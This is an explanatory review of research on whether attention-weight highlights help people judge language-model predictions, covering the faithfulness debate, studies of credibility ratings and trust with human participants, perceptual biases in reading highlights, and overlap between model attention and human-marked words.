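# Do attention highlights help people judge and correct model predictions? Evidence from studies with human participants

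## What are attention highlights, and how can they be tested on people?

An attention highlight colours the words of a text according to a language model's attention weights, with darker colours for larger weights. When the model combines the tokens of its input (words or pieces of words) into a summary of the text, it assigns each token a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights sum to 1. Researchers and developers often present these highlights as explanations. If a classifier labels a film review "negative" and the highlight colours "terrible" dark red, a reader will probably conclude that "terrible" produced the label.

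In *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) trace attention in language processing to a machine translation model by Bahdanau and colleagues. They call each attention weight a direct indication of how important one part of the input is relative to the others. Researchers can test that claim on the model itself by changing the weights and recording what happens to the prediction, but testing whether highlights help people requires experiments with participants. Most of those experiments date from 2016 to 2023 and used recurrent networks, which process a text token by token, or BERT, an early transformer (the architecture behind today's large language models).

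### From scores to a highlight

The simplest attention classifier has a single attention layer. An encoder, often a recurrent network, first turns each token i into a vector h_i that carries information about the token and its surroundings. The attention layer then computes a weight for each vector. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, give the common form:

u_i = tanh(W h_i + b)

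weight_i = exp(u_i · c) / sum over all j of exp(u_j · c)

The model learns W, b and c during training. Once learned, the vector c is the same for every input. The product u_i · c is the token's score, which roughly measures how much the token matters for the task. The exponential makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1.

If the four tokens in the review "the acting was terrible" score 0, 1, 0 and 3, their exponentials are 1, 2.72, 1 and 20.09, which add up to 24.80. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, so the display shows "terrible" in a strong colour, "acting" in a faint one and the other two words with almost none. "Terrible" scores only two points more than "acting", but its weight is more than seven times as large. Serrano and Smith warn that this effect can mislead,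 because a few tokens look dominant even when the decision depends on many tokens with small weights.

To make a prediction, the model multiplies each vector h_i by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to an output layer. Suppose the output layer, applied to each word's vector alone, would return 0, +1, 0 and −3, where positive numbers favour the label "positive". The weighted sum is 0.11 × 1 + 0.81 × (−3), or about −2.3, which gives a 9% probability that the review is positive. "Acting" pushed the prediction towards "positive" and "terrible" pushed it towards "negative", but the highlight shows both in the same colour because attention weights are never negative. The highlight also leaves out the vectors, although a word's contribution depends on its vector as much as on its weight.

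The example is text classification, in which a model assigns a label to a single text. Many of the studies also use natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is asleep". An NLI model of this simple kind uses the hypothesis to calculate the scores, so the weights on the premise change with the hypothesis. Text classification has no second text to compare with the first, and some researchers argue that attention there acts as little more than a gate on each token.

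### Which weights to show in a transformer

A transformer produces many sets of attention weights, so someone has to choose among them or average them before highlighting the text. The base version of BERT, for example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes a separate distribution of weights for every token. A text of 20 tokens therefore produces 144 × 20 = 2,880 distributions.

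The choice matters because heads behave differently. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Some heads put most of their weight on the next or previous token. In one head, the direct object of a verb attended most to that verb in 87% of cases. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a text segment, and changing that attention barely altered the output. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the separator when the head's function does not apply to the text. A designer who uses those layers has to leave out the separator, or the words will have almost no colour. BERT also splits rarer words into pieces, so the designer needs a rule for combining their weights. Clark and colleagues added up the weights that the pieces of a word received.

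*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) gives an example of such a decision. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. For the attention condition, Lai and colleagues averaged the attention from the special token that opens every text across the 12 heads of BERT's final layer, then highlighted the ten words with the highest averages. Classifiers usually base their prediction on this opening token, so it is a natural choice. But Clark and colleagues had found that its attention in the final layer was very broad, about as spread out as an even split over 49 tokens. They measured BERT before any task-specific training, which may concentrate the attention on fewer tokens.

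Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper models, because each layer mixes information between positions. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "terrible" may hold a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed a correction called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with an identity matrix, because each layer also carries its input forward unchanged. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers together to trace the weights back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the input tokens by how much blanking out each one changed the prediction, and compared this ranking with the attention weights of the final layer and with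 rollout. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a small BERT model for film reviews, they compared both methods with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each token. There, rollout did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.13 against 0.09 for the raw weights.

Researchers still average and roll out attention in 2026, but they interpret the results more cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as an approximation that does not follow the exact course of a model's internal vectors. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word. The forbidden word received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed, and the paper describes attention as a signal of routing that does not directly indicate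 what information the model used. An experiment on "BERT's attention" tests one selection from BERT's attention weights, so a disappointing result may be due to that selection.

### Plausible or faithful

Plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

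They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Better performance by users does not show that highlights are faithful either. If a system highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation marks when it was wrong, users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. Experiments on people can therefore show that highlights are convincing or useful, but researchers have to experiment on the model to test faithfulness.

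In 2019 and 2020, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared how attention weights and gradients rank words in recurrent classifiers. On film reviews the two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.37 on a scale where 1 means the same order. The correlation was about 0.65 for a simpler model that encoded each word separately. Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's weights among its tokens and found many texts whose prediction hardly changed, even though one word had carried a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction in place. In one negative review, the highlight moved from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. The likely cause is that the recurrent encoder can spread the evidence over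 the whole text. If every token's vector points to "negative" to the same degree, any weighted average of them does too.

Serrano and Smith tested the narrower question of whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer. In models that attend to whole sentences, they erased the sentence with the highest weight and rescaled the remaining weights. The decision stayed the same in more than 84% of documents on each of four datasets, though erasing the top sentence changed it more often than erasing a random one. They also removed items one after another until the decision changed. This usually took fewer removals when they ranked the items by gradients than by attention weights, but in models without an encoder the two did about equally well. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. They examined only text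 classification, and only the last attention layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention offers *an* explanation and need not be the only one. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also found that attention made little difference in some of the tests. On one set of news articles, a model with all weights fixed as equal scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. They did manage to train whole models that imitated the original predictions with different attention weights, but the weights changed less than in the original experiment. A simple network that saw each word in isolation scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original model's weights and 0.700 with the imitator's, so the learned weights did hold information about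 which words mattered. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why a developer who wants faithful word scores should use attention at all. Gradients and related attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to an output, take account of the whole computation from input to prediction, whereas attention weights record only one point in it.

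The critics have the stronger case on the narrow question. At least for recurrent classifiers, a dark word in an attention highlight is weak evidence that the prediction depended on that word. But none of these four papers showed highlights to participants. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that judging plausibility requires human evaluation, and Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attention may be useful to a user whose goal differs from the developer's.

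### What a study can measure

Studies with participants use six main outcomes.

| Outcome | What the participant does | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility rating | Rates how convincing or helpful a highlight looks | How plausible it is |
| Overlap with human choices | Marks the important words in a text, usually without seeing the model's weights | Whether person and model single out the same words |
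| Forward prediction | Guesses the model's output from the text and the highlight | Whether the highlight conveys how the model behaves |
| Decision accuracy | Makes the judgement personally, with the highlight as an aid | Whether the person's own answers improve |
| Time | Does the same task against the clock | Whether the highlight saves reading |
| Detection of errors | Accepts, rejects or repairs the model's output | Whether the person notices mistakes or over-relies on the model |

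Results on these measures can differ. When the model mislabels a review, a participant who gives the same wrong label is correct in a forward prediction study but wrong in a study of decision accuracy. A highlight may save time by drawing readers to the right sentence or by leading them to stop reading too early, so time is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports accuracy.

Ratings are the easiest outcome to collect, but they only record the impression a highlight makes, and participants can't get them right or wrong. An informative highlight can therefore get a poor rating. The word "Chicago" was a strong sign of an invented review in the data of Lai and colleagues, who suggest that people who only imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it. Few readers would find "Chicago" a convincing reason to suspect a review, so they would probably rate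 a highlight on it poorly. A more dangerous error is a high rating for a misleading highlight. A model that wrongly labels "a terrible waste of a brilliant cast, and I still loved it" as negative might highlight "terrible" and "waste". Both words look like good reasons, so a reader in a hurry may rate the explanation highly and accept the wrong label.

### What to compare a highlight with

Researchers first need to compare highlighted text with plain text, because a score means little unless they know what participants would have done without the highlights. This baseline matters as much for forward prediction as for judgements and reading time, because someone who reads "the acting was terrible" will guess "negative" even without highlights.

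Many studies show the highlight together with the model's prediction. To credit the highlight with an improvement, these studies need a comparison group that sees the prediction alone, not just one that sees the plain text. In the hotel-review task, a simple linear classifier was right on 86.3% of the test reviews, while people working unaided after a tutorial were right on about 60%. Anyone who copied the classifier's label would have gained about 26 points without using the highlights. Hiding the label does not always solve this problem. If a display uses red for words that suggest an invented review and green for words that suggest a genuine one, participants can often infer the prediction from the balance of colours.

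Random highlights test whether any colouring at all makes a system look thorough. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), an experiment on detecting deception, included a condition that highlighted as many words as the real display but chose them at random. Participants trusted the machine's predictions significantly more with the random highlights than without any, though less than with the real ones. Without this condition, researchers would have attributed the whole increase in trust from the real highlights to the quality of the explanation. Permuted attention, in which the researcher shuffles a model's attention weights among the tokens, is a closer control because participants see the same shades on different words.

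Even if attention highlights help people more than random colouring does, the benefit may not be specific to attention. Another attribution method might do as well or better, so some studies include one. A common choice is LIME, which removes words from a text many times over, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. But the two methods' highlights may also differ in how they are displayed. LIME's scores are positive or negative, so Lai and colleagues could show them in two colours, while they showed BERT's attention weights in one. If participants do better with LIME, the reason may be a better choice of words or just the second colour. To tell which, a researcher would also have to show LIME's words in a single colour.

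## Do people find attention highlights credible, and do altered ones lose credibility?

People usually find attention highlights credible, but the highlights lose most of that credibility when researchers randomly move the colours to other words. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested this most directly in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, where they collected ratings of original and permuted attention on two tasks. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the model labels each review positive or negative. In bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, the model answers questions such as where Sandra is, given a story in which Sandra went to the garden and Daniel went to the kitchen.

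### Original and shuffled weights

For each task, Vashishth and colleagues took 100 texts with the model's original attention weights and 100 with permuted weights, and mixed them. Annotators looked at the three words with the largest weights in each text and decided whether those words were relevant to the model's prediction. Vashishth and colleagues do not report how many annotators took part or how they recruited them. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 for IMDB and 0.82 for bAbI. Kappa compares two people's answers and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The results include half-points, such as 79.5% of 100 texts, so they are probably averages of two people's answers.

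The researchers also recorded whether the model's prediction was correct. The table gives the percentage of texts in each of the four resulting groups.

| Task and weights | Correct prediction, relevant words | Correct prediction, irrelevant words | Wrong prediction, relevant words | Wrong prediction, irrelevant words | All with relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 79.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 84 |
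| IMDB, permuted | 9.5 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 12 |
| bAbI, original | 97 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 98.5 |
| bAbI, permuted | 9.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 | 22 |

The last column adds the two groups in which annotators found the words relevant. On IMDB, the total is 79.5 + 4.5 = 84% for the original highlights and 9.5 + 2.5 = 12% for the permuted ones. On bAbI, it is 97 + 1.5 = 98.5% for the original highlights and 9.5 + 12.5 = 22% for the permuted ones. Shuffling the weights lowered this total by 72 points on IMDB and 76.5 points on bAbI. The permuted highlights probably kept some credibility because a shuffle sometimes puts a large weight on a relevant word by chance. This happens more easily in a bAbI story of a few short sentences than in a long film review.

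The annotators had an easy job, because most words in a film review are words like "the" and "was", and a random shuffle usually puts the largest weights on such words. People don't need to understand the model to see that "the" doesn't make a review positive. The permuted highlights did show the weights the model used, because Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights inside the model before it made its prediction. Annotators still rejected 88% of the permuted highlights on IMDB, although the model labelled 84% of those reviews correctly. They were judging whether the words were good reasons for the label, which they could do from their own understanding of film reviews.

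Wrong predictions can also come with credible highlights. The model mislabelled 9% of the IMDB reviews with original weights, and annotators found the highlighted words relevant in half of those cases. That is only about nine reviews, so the share is only a rough estimate. One of the paper's examples suggests how this can happen. A review calls a film great but says it is "too bad" the film is not available on home video, and the three largest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad". These words include evidence for both labels and are all highlighted in one colour, so the highlight would look relevant whichever label the model chose.

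### Choosing between two highlights

If annotators accept nearly all highlights, a yes-or-no question can't show which ones are better. Researchers comparing two models therefore often show people both models' highlights for the same text and ask which they think are better.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, used this method to test whether people prefer the highlights of a model that has learned from human rationales. They used 2,000 film reviews and highlighted whole sentences instead of single words. In the 1,800 training reviews, people had marked the passages that best supported the label. Strout and colleagues trained two convolutional networks that represent each sentence as a vector and combine the vectors using weights. The ordinary attention model learned its sentence weights from the labels alone. The other model also learned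 from the marked passages and weighted each sentence by the probability that a person would choose it as a rationale.

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw two copies of a review, each with three highlighted sentences, along with the model's label. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or said the two were equal. Strout and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed a check question, and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree on each review. They used the 166 of the 200 test reviews that both models had labelled correctly.

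Workers preferred ordinary attention to three randomly picked sentences in 95 of 166 reviews (57.23%), preferred the random sentences in 15.66%, and found the two equal in 27.12%. This result is weaker than the one for permuted attention on IMDB, but random sentences are also harder to beat than random words. The reviews averaged about 32 sentences, of which people had marked about eight as rationales. Three sentences drawn at random from such a review have a 59% chance of including at least one that people had marked.

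Workers preferred the sentences highlighted by the model with rationale training in 43.47% of the reviews and those highlighted by the ordinary attention model in 20.48%. They called the two equal in 36.14%. In one positive review, the ordinary model gave its largest weight to a sentence about the constraints that New York society places on a character, while the model with rationale training chose "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". Overlap may partly explain the many ties, since the two models shared at least one of their three highlighted sentences in about two thirds of the test reviews.

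Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, ran a similar comparison with single words. Their model predicts how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the source of the feeling is "I", the target is "my collaborator" and the rationale is "respect". The model is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with an attention layer. To train the attention, Zhong and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

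total loss = classification loss + 0.3 × sum over all i of A_i · log(A_i / Â_i)

Here Â_i is the model's attention weight on token i, and A_i is a target weight. The words in the human rationale share a total target of 1 equally, and every other word has a target of 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. In the example, "respect" has a target of 1, so the sum is −log(Â) for that word. If the model gives "respect" a weight of 0.25, the sum is 1.39, and if it gives a weight of 0.9, the sum falls to 0.11. The model can therefore lower its loss by attending to the words that people marked. Training with this loss also raised the model's accuracy in classifying the feeling on MPQA, a corpus of news text with annotated opinions, from 62.4% to 68.7%.

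Zhong and colleagues took 40 MPQA examples from each of five splits of the data, using only those that both models got right with a confidence above 0.5. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure-8 saw the two highlights for each example and decided whether each was a sensible explanation. If both were, they also chose the one they preferred. In about 700 judgements, workers called the ordinary attention sensible 87.9% of the time, which left rationale training little room for improvement, and the trained attention 93.3%. The most common verdict on which was better was a draw (47.3%), but workers favoured the trained attention more often (34.7%) than the ordinary attention (18.0%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 6 × 10⁻⁸).

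### Less colour on punctuation

Attention highlights can also become more credible without human rationales. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports that ordinary LSTM models put a lot of their attention on punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. On QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, it made up 11.6% of the tokens and received 23.0% of the attention.

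They suspected that this happens because the LSTM spreads information over the whole text, so the vector at a full stop can be about as useful to the model as the vector at "delicious". To measure how similar the vectors were, they averaged the cosines between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text. A value of 1 means that all the vectors point in the same direction. The ordinary LSTM scored 0.53 on Yelp. They then trained a "Diversity LSTM", whose loss penalizes high similarity, and the score fell to 0.06. Accuracy on Yelp hardly changed (95.6% before and 95.4% after), but the share of attention on punctuation dropped from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp and from 23.0% to 3.4% on QQP.

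For the human evaluation, Mohankumar and colleagues drew 200 examples from each of four datasets: Yelp, QQP, bAbI and SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Their raters were 15 in-house annotators, all computer science graduates, so this was not a crowdsourced study. Three of them judged each example, and the majority decided. They saw the text, both models' predictions and both highlights, and answered three questions:

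- Which highlight explains the prediction better overall?
- Which one covers all the words needed for the prediction (completeness)?
- Which one colours only important words (correctness)?

The table shows how often they chose the Diversity LSTM. The ordinary LSTM received the rest.

| Dataset | Better overall | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| SNLI | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
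| QQP | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

On Yelp, the Diversity LSTM's advantage was much larger for correctness than for completeness. This fits its main improvement on that dataset, which was to remove highlighting from punctuation, which nobody would count as a reason. Both models' highlights may have covered the important words reasonably well, which would explain the smaller difference in completeness.

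These percentages are higher than those of Strout and colleagues or Zhong and colleagues, partly because the answer options differed. Mohankumar and colleagues let annotators skip an example if they couldn't decide, but did not offer "equal" as an answer. If ties are excluded, the models with rationale training won 68% of comparisons in Strout and colleagues' experiment and 66% in Zhong and colleagues'. The preferences on SNLI and Yelp are in the same range, and only QQP and bAbI show a clearly larger effect. The in-house annotators may also have been less neutral than strangers recruited online, and Mohankumar and colleagues do not mention hiding which model had produced which highlight.

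The bAbI results show how much it matters whether annotators judge a highlight alone or compare it with another. Annotators in the experiment by Vashishth and colleagues accepted 98.5% of the ordinary attention highlights on bAbI, while ordinary attention won only 1% of the comparisons in the experiment by Mohankumar and colleagues. The models were not identical, so some of the gap may come from the highlights themselves, but even the same highlight could produce both results. Suppose a highlight has the darkest colour on "garden" and some colour on "the" and a full stop. An annotator who sees only the top three words could reasonably call it relevant and still prefer a cleaner highlight shown next to it. A highlight that most annotators find acceptable can therefore lose nearly every comparison.

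All of these comparisons used recurrent or convolutional networks with one set of attention weights per text, so the results may not apply to averaged attention from BERT. Clark and colleagues found that BERT spreads some of its attention over dozens of tokens, which could make a highlight look unfocused even if its darkest words are well chosen.

### Random highlights can still raise trust

People who reject random highlights when asked to rate them may still be influenced by them when busy with another task. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, random highlights raised participants' trust in a machine that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or invented. The real highlights in this study showed weights from a linear classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight, rather than attention. They still looked much like attention highlights, because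 the ten words with the largest weights appeared in shades of blue, with no sign of which label each word supported.

Each condition had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. The researchers defined trust as the percentage of reviews on which participants gave the same answer as the machine. Participants' answers matched the machine's 78.7% of the time with the real highlights and 73.4% with the random ones. The difference was significant (p < 0.001), so the choice of highlighted words accounted for only part of the extra trust.

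Other uninformative details had a similar effect. Some participants saw a false statement that the machine was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. They followed its labels more often than participants who saw no accuracy statement. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". Participants may have taken the bare percentage as a sign that someone had tested the system, without thinking about what the number meant.

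Unlike a credibility rating, this measure does not require people to inspect the highlights. The annotators who rated permuted attention were asked about the highlighted words, while the hotel-review participants only had to judge the review. Most real users are closer to the hotel-review participants. A doctor or content moderator who sees a prediction with some coloured words will rarely stop to ask whether the colours make sense. So even if people give random highlights a low rating in a careful experiment, users may not ignore them in practice.

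More trust is not necessarily bad, since the classifier was far more accurate than people working without help. It matters more whether the highlights helped people follow correct labels and reject wrong ones. In every condition that showed the machine's label, participants followed correct labels more often than wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant with the random highlights (p = 0.015) but not with the real ones. This does not show that random highlights work better, because the researchers did not test the two differences against each other. Still, there is no sign here that the extra trust in the real highlights went mainly to correct predictions.

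### The same colour can look more or less important

Even people who try to read a highlight carefully don't read its colours exactly as the designer intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw the same 150 sentences from online reviews and was told that a model had analysed their sentiment. Every word had a red background, with its strength chosen at random for each worker. Workers rated one word in each sentence by answering "How important (1-7) do you think the word was to the model?", which produced 7,500 ratings.

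Random colours suit this test because they have no connection with the words. If people read only the colours, two words with the same shade should receive the same rating on average. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each rating from the strength of the colour and other features of the word and sentence, while allowing for some people giving higher ratings than others. Short words received lower ratings than long words with the same colour. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning received higher ratings, as did words in short sentences. Capital letters, the word's grammatical role and when the sentence appeared in the experiment also affected the ratings.

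The effect of word length probably has a visual cause. Schuff and colleagues used a fixed-width font, so longer words had larger coloured areas. The effect of sentiment is more likely to come from people's beliefs about the task. Someone who thinks that "awful" should matter in a review may assume that it mattered to the model, even if its colour is faint. Similarly, people may dismiss a strongly coloured comma because they think it shouldn't matter. Schuff and colleagues describe this as people explaining the model by analogy with their own reasoning. It makes highlights less useful for finding unexpected model behaviour, because readers are likely to discount the surprising words.

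Word length also had a significant effect in two more experiments, one on fact-checking in German and one with scores from integrated gradients, an attribution method, so the effect isn't limited to English or to random colours. Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. When they showed the scores as bar charts instead of coloured backgrounds, word length no longer had a significant influence. They also used their statistical model to estimate where people would read a colour as too strong or too weak, and adjusted the colours to compensate. This reduced the drift in ratings during the experiment.

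*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. It analysed ratings from 64 participants who saw random colours and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the parts of the input. It again found effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and the order of the sentences. Sentence length had no detectable effect with random colours, so that part of the earlier result may depend on the type of text.

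They also found that the colour of one word affects how important a neighbouring word seems. In a phrase like "New York", a strong colour on "New" can make "York" seem more important than its own colour indicates. If the neighbouring word isn't part of the same phrase, a strong colour on it can instead make the word seem less important. The effect within a phrase came from the word on the left when the colours were random, but from the word on the right when they showed SHAP scores. The finding that neighbours matter is therefore better supported than any rule about direction.

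The strength of a word's colour was still by far the best predictor of its rating in the statistical model for the random colours, with a test statistic of 581 compared with 16 for word length. The distortions are modest but systematic, so recruiting more raters won't remove them. They can also affect comparisons between models. If one model tends to put its weight on long adjectives and another on short verbs, people may judge the first model's highlights clearer partly because its coloured areas are larger.

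### Convincing highlights that are not faithful

Credibility ratings work well for finding misplaced highlights, such as dark colours on commas, random function words or plot summaries, because raters can recognise these problems from the text alone. Raters cannot detect when the highlighted words are sensible but the model relied on something else, because the screen would look the same if the model had used those words.

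Zhong and colleagues tested the same attention on people and on the model, and their results show that people can find highlights sensible even when attention ranks many other words above the most influential one. To identify that word, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. They then went through the words from most to least attention and counted how many they had to check before they reached the most influential one. On MPQA, they had to check 17 words on average for the model with rationale training. The words ranked above the most influential one held 69% of the attention, whereas a random ranking would give about 50%. Yet workers had called this model's highlights sensible 93.3% of the time and preferred them to ordinary attention.

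The same training had a very different result on a second dataset, GFBF, which contains sentences about one party helping or harming another. For correct predictions, the number of words to check fell from 8.5 with ordinary attention to 2.0 with trained attention, so the highlights did become more faithful. Zhong and colleagues suspect the length of the rationales explains the difference. Rationales in GFBF had fewer than two words on average, such as "hurt" or "worsen", while those in MPQA had more than four and often included words the model didn't need. In "dissatisfaction over the Taiwan issue", for example, the rationale was "dissatisfaction over", but "dissatisfaction" is probably enough to recognise the feeling, even though a person would have no reason to object to seeing both words highlighted.

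The masking test can understate a word's influence. If a sentence contains two strongly negative words, removing either one may barely change the prediction because the other is still there. The 17 words on MPQA are therefore only an approximate measure of how unfaithful the attention was. Still, the attention ranked the influential words worse than a random order would, and this problem did not show up in the ratings.

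Annotators in the study by Mohankumar and colleagues preferred the Diversity LSTM's highlights to the ordinary LSTM's on both Yelp and SNLI. Faithfulness, measured by how well attention agreed with gradients, improved on Yelp, where the average correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79, but on SNLI it fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.51. The SNLI correlations varied a lot between examples, so the fall may not mean much, but the result shows that people can prefer new highlights that do no better on this measure. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) had three raters score whether highlights captured what drove a model's predictions. The original attention received 3.00 out of 4, and two altered versions received 1.00 and 2.67. Credibility therefore followed how relevant the highlighted words looked, even where the highlights hid what the model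 used.

Training a model to produce more convincing highlights may make its mistakes harder to notice. Strout and colleagues looked at the reviews that both of their models had mislabelled. The model with rationale training tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. There were too few of these reviews for a firm conclusion, and no raters saw them, because Strout and colleagues, like Zhong and colleagues, limited the comparison to correct predictions. The raters' preferences show which highlights people like when the model is right, but a user deciding whether to accept a prediction doesn't know whether it is right. For a mislabelled review, the less convincing highlight might be more useful, because a sentence that contradicts the label gives the reader a reason to check it.

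## Do models attend to the same words as people?

In short reviews, some models put their largest attention weights on many of the words that people consider important. But the match varies widely between models and weakens as texts get longer. Researchers measure it by asking people to mark the important words before seeing any highlights. Credibility ratings can't measure it, because a person may accept a reasonable highlight even if they would have chosen other words.

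### Collecting human attention maps

A human attention map records which words a person marked as important for a judgement. For *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020), Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 15,000 of these maps on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each of 5,000 Yelp restaurant reviews was given to three workers, who decided whether it was positive, negative or neither and highlighted the words that indicated the sentiment they had chosen.

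The workers had to read the whole review and choose a label before they marked any words. Sen and colleagues chose this order after a pilot in which eight participants tried both this and marking words as they read. Agreement on phrases was 73% when participants read first and 69% when they marked as they read. That is a small difference for eight people, but the order affects what the maps mean, because someone who has already chosen "negative" will look for words that justify it. The map then records a justification more than the process of reading.

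Workers often marked different words to justify their labels. Some marked only the strongest keywords, while others marked whole sentences. One review complained about microwaved chicken but recommended the restaurant for a quick meal, and the three workers who read it labelled it positive, negative and neither. The worker who chose "positive" marked "go for it", and the one who chose "negative" marked "otherwise look elsewhere".

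To separate shared choices from personal ones, Sen and colleagues built two maps for each review. The consensus map contained only the words that all three workers marked, and the wider map contained every word that at least one worker marked. In 50-word reviews, a single worker marked 10 to 12 words on average. The consensus map contained 5 words, a tenth of the review, and the wider map contained 22, almost half.

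### How the overlap score works

Human maps only divide words into marked and unmarked, while attention weights vary continuously. Sen and colleagues compare the two with a score called AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the weights separate marked words from unmarked ones. It is equivalent to taking every possible pair of one marked and one unmarked word and counting how often the marked word has the larger weight:

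AUC = (pairs in which the marked word has the larger weight + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a worker reads "The waiter was rude and slow" and marks "rude" and "slow". A model gives the six words, in order, weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.05, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.15. Pairing each of the two marked words with each of the four unmarked words makes eight pairs. "Rude" has a larger weight than all four unmarked words. "Slow" has a larger weight than "the", "was" and "and", but a smaller one than "waiter". The marked word has the larger weight in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 7/8 = 0.875. The AUC would be 1 if every marked word had a larger weight than every unmarked word, and random weights give 0.5 on average.

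The AUC depends only on the order of the weights. If the model had spread its attention almost evenly, with slightly more on "rude" and "slow" than on the rest, the AUC would be 1, but a reader would see six words in nearly the same shade.

The same formula can compare two people. If a second worker marks "waiter", "rude" and "slow", the pairs "rude"–"waiter" and "slow"–"waiter" are ties, and this worker also scores 0.875 against the first. Ties are common between people because they either mark a word or leave it unmarked. A model's score can also rise because of how it ranks words that a person would leave unmarked, so the score between two people is a useful reference point for a model but not a strict upper limit.

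### Longer reviews, less overlap

Sen and colleagues trained two recurrent networks with an attention layer. The one-directional network processes a review from left to right, so the vector at each word reflects only that word and the ones before it. The bidirectional network adds a pass from right to left. They also trained a rationale model, which selects some of the words and predicts from those alone. The table gives the AUC for reviews of three lengths.

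| Words in review | Two people | Bidirectional network and one person | Bidirectional network and consensus | One-directional network and one person | Rationale model and one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.79 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.62–0.63 |
| 100 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51–0.52 |

On 50-word reviews, the bidirectional network agreed with a worker almost as well as another worker did, but workers agreed only modestly with each other. If one person marks 10 of 50 words and another marks 12, an AUC of 0.73 means they share about six or seven.

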